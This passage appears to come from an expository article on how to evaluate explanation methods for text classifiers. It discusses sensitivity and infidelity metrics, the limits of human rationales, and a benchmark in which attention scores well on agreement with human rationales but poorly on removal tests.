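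*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) measures how similar the model's activations are for pairs of different texts and how similar the explanations are, then correlates the two. If the method is good, pairs with more similar activations should have more similar explanations.

Both measures improve on human intuition by using evidence from the model. However, activations also carry information that has no effect on the prediction. Replacing "plot" with "story" might change many activations without changing the reason for the prediction, while a small change to the right activations could make the prediction depend on "but" instead of "superb". Planted cues avoid this problem more directly, because the researcher can edit the other words and check that the label still follows the cue.

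### The same doubt about human rationales

If people can't tell which edits preserve a model's reason, they may also be unable to identify the reason itself. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to 65.7% accuracy on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions. They then left every question blank, so that the model saw only the passage and the four options. It gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

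A person could hardly answer without the question, so annotators would probably mark part of it as evidence. Ju and colleagues conclude that human rationales cannot serve as the correct explanation. They still give the rationales some weight, because most saliency methods don't use the annotations, and agreement with people probably reflects something about the model.

The conclusion seems right, but the paper's own argument limits what this experiment shows. Getting the same answer with and without the question doesn't prove that the model reached it in the same way. BERT may have used the question when it was there and relied on other cues when it was missing. The result shows that the model often did not need the question, which is a weaker claim than that it ignored the question.

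### Stable explanations that ignore the model

A high consistency score has the opposite weakness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in an explanation $\Phi$ when the input $x$ of a model $f$ moves by at most $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{\|y-x\| \leq r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

Lower sensitivity is better. (Yin and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a different measure, how easily the prediction flips.) An explanation that never changes, such as one that gives every word a score of 0.1, gets the best possible sensitivity, zero, without using the model at all.

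Yeh and colleagues therefore pair it with infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

where $I$ is a random edit to the input. In the running example, deleting "superb" lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.37 and deleting "plot" lowers it by 0.02. If each deletion is equally likely and every word scores 0.1, the gaps are 0.27 and 0.08, so the infidelity is about 0.04. Leave-one-out scores would have an infidelity of zero for these edits. The result depends on which edits the researcher chooses, so it inherits the problems of removal tests, but it does expose the constant explanation.

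Stability and fidelity don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of explanations over nearby inputs, as in SmoothGrad, improved both in most cases. Too much averaging would produce the same explanation for every input.

### Attention is stable but fails the removal tests

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues may contain a real example of a stable explanation with little in it. They report the consistency score MAP together with both removal scores. These are the results for RoBERTa-large on English sentiment:

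| Method | MAP (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 75.9 | 0.095 | 0.301 |
| LIME | 62.9 | 0.505 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 0.260 | 0.130 |

Attention ranks first on MAP and last on both removal scores. Deleting the words that attention ranked highest hardly affected the model, while deleting the human rationales lowered the model's confidence by 0.234.

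Wang and colleagues think the removal scores are "not accurate and consistent enough" for attention. They point out that on the LSTM, all three methods match human rationales about equally well, yet attention has a much worse sufficiency score. On sentence similarity with RoBERTa-base, attention matches human rationales better than integrated gradients does but again has a worse sufficiency score.

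This argument is not convincing. The removal scores depend only on which tokens a method selects, and the calculation is the same for every method. The argument also uses plausibility to judge a measure of faithfulness. Two methods can match human rationales equally well on average while selecting different words, and the model may rely on one set more than the other.

Wang and colleagues also report that, for integrated gradients and LIME, MAP follows the same trend across the three models as the removal scores. Their figures fully support this in only two of four cases (integrated gradients on sentiment and LIME on similarity). Even full agreement would show only that the measures rank models the same way for a given method, while the dispute about attention is over how the measures rank methods.

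A simpler explanation is that attention often gave high scores to words that mattered little to the prediction. Its scores came from the last layer, where mixing between positions makes a high weight poor evidence that the word itself mattered. Removal tests have their own faults, but all three methods were tested on the same model with the same kind of deletion. Attention did better on sentence similarity with the same model, where it nearly tied with integrated gradients on comprehensiveness (0.399 against 0.400) and beat them on sufficiency (0.136 against 0.224; lower is better).

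MAP can also reward the wrong behaviour when an edit changes the prediction, because it takes no account of the prediction.

Suppose "superb" becomes "passable" in the running example and the label flips to negative. A faithful method's ranking might change from "superb, but, acting, thin" to "thin, but, acting, passable", which gets a MAP of 0.48. A method that ranks words from left to right would give "the, plot, is, thin" both times and get a perfect MAP of 1.
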